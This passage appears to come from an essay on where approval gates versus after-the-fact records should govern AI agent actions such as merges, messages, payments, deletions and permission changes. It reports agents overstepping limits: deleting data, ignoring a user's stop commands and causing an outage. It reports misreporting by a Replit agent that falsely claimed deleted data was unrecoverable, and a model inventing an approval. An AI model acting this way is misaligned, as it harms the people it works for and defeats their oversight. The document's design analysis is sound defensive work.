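Relying on a record works best for versioned files, because the system keeps the earlier versions. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, June 2026) reported that OpenAI reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions about 30 minutes after they ended. That is soon enough for a change still waiting for approval, but the article notes that the warning can also arrive after someone has merged the change into the main code, where other people may already be running it. The barrier therefore belongs at the merge rather than at each edit.

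A record can't stand in for a barrier when an agent sends a message, though a short delay can help. If the harness held messages to new recipients for ten minutes and posted a notice in the response stream, the tenant could cancel them before they went out. This would work only if the tenant read the notice in time, so a document like a payslip should still wait for approval.

A record is enough for some payments but not others. Lampson describes undoing transactions as the financial system's main security tool. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that signatures on small cheques often go unchecked unless someone disputes the payment, and they suggest that a game with many tiny payments should warn the player only when the total passes a limit. A cap for an agent should also apply to the total, because an agent can make many small payments in a minute. With the values above, a cap of about $48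 would be a reasonable starting point, but a transfer the bank can't reverse needs approval at a much lower amount.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the backup, and the agent may be wrong about whether one exists. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes an investor whose Replit coding agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. The agent told the investor that the data was unrecoverable, but it wasn't. In another of Huang's cases, an agent was deleting a Meta researcher's email and continued despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, until she ended the process by hand. If the deleted email had gone to a trash folder that the agent couldn't empty, she could have restored it, and stopping the agent would have been less urgent.

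Backups don't undo every consequence of deletion. Huang also describes an Amazon coding tool that deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Restoring the environment could not undo the outage, so deletions in a running service need a gate even if every file is backed up. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for irreversible actions. It adds that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, which is another reason to require approval only for the actions that need it.

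A permission change can remove the barriers on every other action in the table, and may also give the agent access to the log. It can therefore be harmful even though an administrator can reverse the setting in seconds.

Few users would work out such a sorting themselves, so products should apply it by default. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends giving users practical controls and guidance for constraining agents before a run begins. A tenant could then loosen the rule for the landlord without having to think of a rule about payslips.

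Sometimes a record should replace a barrier even though the action is irreversible. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe a doctor who needs a patient's records from another practice in an emergency. The doctor gives an identity number and a reason, gets temporary access, and knows that someone will audit the entry later. The patient could die if access were refused, and a doctor who lied to get it could lose their career. An agent shouldn't be able to use this kind of override by itself, since it has no career to lose and, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.1, may invent the approval it needs. The tenant could instead have a button that overrides the gate once and records who pressed it and why.
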